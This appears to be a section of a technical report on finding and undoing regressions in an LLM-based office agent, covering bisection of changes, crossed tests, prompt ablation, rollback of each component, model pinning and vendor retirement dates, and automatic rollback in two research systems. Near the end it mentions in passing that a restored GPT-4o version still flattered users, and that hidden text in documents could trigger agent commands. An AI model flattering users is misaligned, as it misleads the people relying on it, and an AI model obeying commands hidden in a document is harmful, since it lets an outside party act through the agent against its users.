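The search starts from a list of everything that changed and when. For the office agent, the list covers the model and its settings, the system prompt, each skill and its description, the tools, the search index, the memory and the harness. Chawla and Koul's replay tool, Chronicle, saves the model version and sampling settings with each recorded model call, so comparing recordings from before and after a decline shows whether either changed.

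The model name in an agent's configuration doesn't always show which model is running. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer's files don't show this change, so the owners also need to copy entries from their vendors' changelogs into the record.

Before searching the list of recorded changes, the team should run the last version known to work on the requests that now fail. If that version fails too, the cause is probably something the team didn't record, such as a supplier's switch to scanned pages, and undoing the recorded changes won't help. If it succeeds, the cause is on the list.

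### Halving the list

Suppose the owners made 16 changes between the version that worked and the one that fails, and change 11 did the damage. An engineer could undo the changes one at a time, but halving is much faster:

| Changes installed | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Works | 9 to 16 |
| 1 to 12 | Fails | 9 to 12 |
| 1 to 10 | Works | 11 and 12 |
| 1 to 11 | Fails | 11 |

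Each comparison rules out half of the remaining changes, so finding the responsible one among n changes takes log₂ n comparisons, rounded up. That is four comparisons for 16 changes and seven for 100.

An agent's results vary from run to run, and one wrong comparison sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The engineer can make each comparison more reliable by testing only the kind of request whose success rate fell most. Suppose success on foreign-currency reports has fallen from 90% to 50%. The engineer runs 20 such reports at each step and counts a version as broken if 14 or fewer succeed. This rule misjudges a healthy version about 1% of the time and a broken one about 2% of the time, so the whole search is right at least 92% of the time. If success had fallen only to 80%, the same reliability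 would require more than 200 runs at every step.

### Changes that do harm only together

Halving assumes that a single change caused the regression. Suppose instead that change 3 reworded the description of the office agent's summarising skill, and change 12 installed a new model. Neither change causes a problem alone, but together they make the agent open the summarising skill for requests that need the extraction skill.

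The search now finds that the agent works with changes 1 to 8, fails with 1 to 12, and works with 1 to 10 and 1 to 11. It therefore identifies change 12 as the cause, and the team concludes that the new model is bad at extracting figures. If the two changes had arrived in the opposite order, the search would have identified the description instead. Going back to the old model restores the lost tasks, so the team may never discover its mistake. The team also loses everything the new model does better, although rewording one sentence would have restored the tasks.

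A crossed comparison reveals the problem by testing all four combinations on the same tasks. The success rates might be:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old description** | 90% | 91% |
| **New description** | 90% | 74% |

With the old model, the new description makes no difference. With the new model, it costs 17 points. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

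(74 − 91) − (90 − 90) = −17 points

An interaction near zero would mean that the two changes act separately. If runs are independent, measuring an interaction takes four times as many runs in total as measuring the difference between two versions with the same precision, because the interaction's error combines the errors of four success rates instead of two.

Crossing all 16 changes would require testing 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. Starting from the change that halving found requires fewer tests. The engineer installs change 12 alone on the old version. If the agent works, change 12 causes the failure only in combination with another change, so the engineer searches changes 1 to 11 by halving, with change 12 always installed. This takes at most four more comparisons. A crossed test of the two suspects can then confirm the result.

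### Removing prompt lines one at a time

If the search leads to a rewritten system prompt, the engineer ablates it by removing one line, rerunning the affected tasks, and restoring that line before removing the next, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's prompt in April 2026.

Ablation can miss a harmful instruction that appears twice. If one line requires short answers and another limits them to 25 words, removing either line may change nothing, because the other still cuts short the model's written reasoning. The engineer can catch this by also adding each new line separately to the old prompt, where either one would cause the regression by itself.

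With 40 lines to test, a few false alarms are likely, so the engineer should retest any suspicious line on new tasks before blaming it.

### What rollback means for each component

| Component | How to go back | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or setting | Restore the earlier text or value | Open conversations still contain work done under the new one |
| Skill | Restore the whole folder, including the description | Other skills may rely on the newer version |
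| Tool | Reinstall the old version | An outside service may reject its calls |
| Model weights | Load a saved checkpoint or request the older version | The vendor may have retired it |
| Memory | Restore a dated copy | The agent loses the useful notes it has made since |
| Actions in the world | Correct each one | Some actions have no reverse |

Prompts are usually quicker to change than models, as OpenAI found in the GPT-4o incident. Memory is harder to restore than either because good and bad notes are mixed together. If every note is labeled with the version of the agent that wrote it, the owners can delete only those from the faulty period. They also have to look for later notes that drew on the bad ones.

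Rolling back a skill doesn't correct the work the agent has already done. If the office agent filled in 40 figures a day for three days and got a quarter of them wrong, the budget sheet contains about 30 errors among 120 entries. Restoring the old skill prevents further errors, but someone has to recheck all 120 figures. The traces show which cells the agent changed, but not who has since copied a wrong number into a presentation.

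### Why a working combination must be stored whole

Restoring one old component can cause an error that neither the old agent nor the new one would have made. Suppose a revised extraction skill stored revenue in thousands of dollars, and the agent's memory now contains the note "northern region, third quarter: 4,200". The owners find an unrelated fault in the revision and restore the old skill, which treats stored amounts as whole dollars. It reads the note as $4,200 instead of $4.2 million.

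A change to an agent's tools can also be hard to reverse. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent with different built-in tools. The old tool for reading files took a position in bytes, while the new one takes line numbers. If a skill written for the old tool includes an instruction to start reading at byte 2,000, and the model passes 2,000 to the new tool as a line number, it will read the wrong part of the file or find nothing. Google shut down the old version 18 days after releasing the new one, so users could restore the old tools only during that period.

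Search indexes depend on their embedding model in the same way, but a vendor can make a new model compatible with existing indexes. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog, describes a replacement embedding model in November 2026 that places texts in the same numerical space as its predecessor, so customers didn't have to rebuild their indexes.

An agent with five components and three saved versions of each has 243 possible combinations (3⁵), most of which have never run. The owners should therefore save each release that passes its tests as a complete set, including the memory format, the index and the settings. If they restore only part of a set, they need to test the result as a new agent.

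### Pinning a model that the vendor will retire

A company can keep a model from changing by pinning it, which means requesting a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The model behind a general name can change. Google's "gemini-flash-latest", for example, switched models in January and May 2026. Pinning doesn't protect against faults in the vendor's servers, and it works only until the vendor retires the version.

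| Vendor | Upcoming retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and o3, 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers them |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 22 January 2027 | They fail |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But it scheduled only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October to 14 January, without explaining the difference. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base model does. OpenAI also scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own code. A company with no other copies of its old prompts would have needed to save them before then.

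According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. It keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again someday, but a customer who needs to roll back this week can't use them. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, which Anthropic still offers to paying users and, on request, through the API. Settings can also disappear. The latest version of Anthropic's API rejects the three parameters that control how randomly the model chooses its words, so a saved configuration that uses them needs editing before it will run there.

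Google's rerouting is more convenient but riskier, because the agent keeps running on a different model, possibly with a silent regression, instead of stopping. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks when Google began sending its traffic to 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted nine. According to Releasebot's copy of the changelog, Argon's replacement can use more tokens for reasoning, and customers are advised to review their output limits and timeouts. An output limit that was more than enough for Argon could cut off the new model's answers.

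Providers can also give little notice of these changes. On 18 September, Google told users of its Gemini 2.5 models that it had not deprecated them and would serve them until further notice. On 2 November, it announced the retirement of 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and scheduled the rerouting for 1 December.

Customers who buy access to models through Microsoft's Foundry service can set a deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when its current version retires, or never upgrade and stop working at retirement. If a customer makes no choice, Microsoft upgrades the model at retirement. Stopping is safer for an agent whose mistakes would be serious, provided its owners have already tested a replacement. Microsoft recommends that every production application have a named owner for its model, a record of retirement dates and a tested fallback.

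### Reversal without a person

Some systems roll back by themselves. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to research questions about images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Late in training, the model's entropy fell sharply while its scores stopped improving, and it kept repeating a few search strategies. Low entropy can also be a sign of justified confidence, so the system rolls back only when two conditions hold for several checks in a row:

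H̄_before − H̄_now ≥ δ_H and |ā_now − ā_before| ≤ δ_a

H̄ is the recent average entropy, ā is the recent average score for correct answers, and the δ values are thresholds, which Tai and colleagues don't report. For example, with thresholds of 0.10 for entropy and 0.01 for the score, a fall in entropy from 0.60 to 0.45 would count if the score moved from 0.400 to 0.405, but not if it rose to 0.450.

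The system then restores the last checkpoint from before the collapse, along with the optimizer state, which is a running record of past updates. It resumes training with a stronger reward for variety and a learning rate cut from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the reported run, the system went back to step 20, and by step 25 entropy had recovered and the score on validation questions was higher than in the original continuation.

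This was one rescue in one training run, and Tai and colleagues didn't test the rollback or the new settings alone. With the old settings, the restored model might have collapsed again. The rule would also miss some failures. It would not trigger for the PPO networks that Moalla and colleagues studied, which collapsed with high entropy. It would also not trigger for a score that fell by more than δ_a, because the rule requires the score to have stopped moving.

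*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for the skills of an agent that uses websites. The agent writes its skills as short programs and records whether each use succeeds. If a skill succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 uses, the system quarantines it so that the agent can no longer find it. The system later writes a new version from recent successful runs instead of restoring the old one.

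Simple probability shows what the 60% rule can catch. The table assumes that uses succeed or fail independently.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 uses fall below the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% |

The rule is good at removing a skill that has broken badly and almost never removes a healthy one. But it would usually take a long time to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%. It would also eventually quarantine a skill that has always succeeded 65% of the time because its task is hard. Comparing each skill with its own earlier rate, as *EvoMoSkill* does, avoids that mistake. The rule is also slow for rarely used skills, since a skill used twice a week takes ten weeks to build up 20 results.

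He and colleagues did not test the quarantine separately. The benchmark's websites barely change, and they expect the mechanism to matter mainly in live use. SCAFFOLD's skills can call one another, but the description of the quarantine doesn't cover what happens to a skill that depends on a quarantined one. The system also periodically trains the model on its successful runs, so removing a skill's program doesn't remove habits the model has already learned from it.

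Neither study measures how well rollback works in a deployed agent. The earlier sections describe incidents in live products, not experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic both restored earlier versions, but neither published a comparison of the restored version with a repaired new one. The undone revision in the robot system DynaHarness is clearer evidence that reversing a known change can restore what it destroyed.

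### Going back or repairing forward

A rollback also removes whatever the change improved. In the example at the start of this report, a revised extraction skill produced eight regressions and ten gains. Undoing the revision restores eight tasks and loses ten, so it is worthwhile only if a regression does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a gain does good. That may well be true. If the ten tasks used to fail with an error message, losing them again means staff do the work by hand, while the eight regressions may be wrong figures that nobody notices.

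When the old version is available and known to work, it usually makes sense to restore it first and repair the new one afterwards, so that users don't have to wait for the repair. However, the restored version has to be sound. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI went back to was still flattering users.

If the owners know which requests the new version handles worse, they can send only those to the old version, as Sheng and Lu tried with the requests most likely to flip. In the crossed example, restoring the old description would solve the problem while keeping the new model.

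Security is a strong reason to repair forward rather than restore an old version. Suppose a recent release of the office agent's file reader stopped hidden text in a document from triggering commands. Restoring last month's complete set of components would bring that vulnerability back. The owners would need to add the security fix to the old set and rerun the tests, because that combination is also new. If the old set used a hosted model, they may be unable to restore it at all. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to retire a hosted model in an emergency if it finds a security or compliance problem.

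Repairs can set up a correction cascade if someone later fixes the original fault. The record of changes should therefore state which fault each repair compensates for, so that the owners know when to remove the repair.

A rollback to an older hosted model works only until the provider retires that model. A company that returns to Claude Opus 4.5 in early December 2026 has about seven weeks to make its agent work with a newer model.
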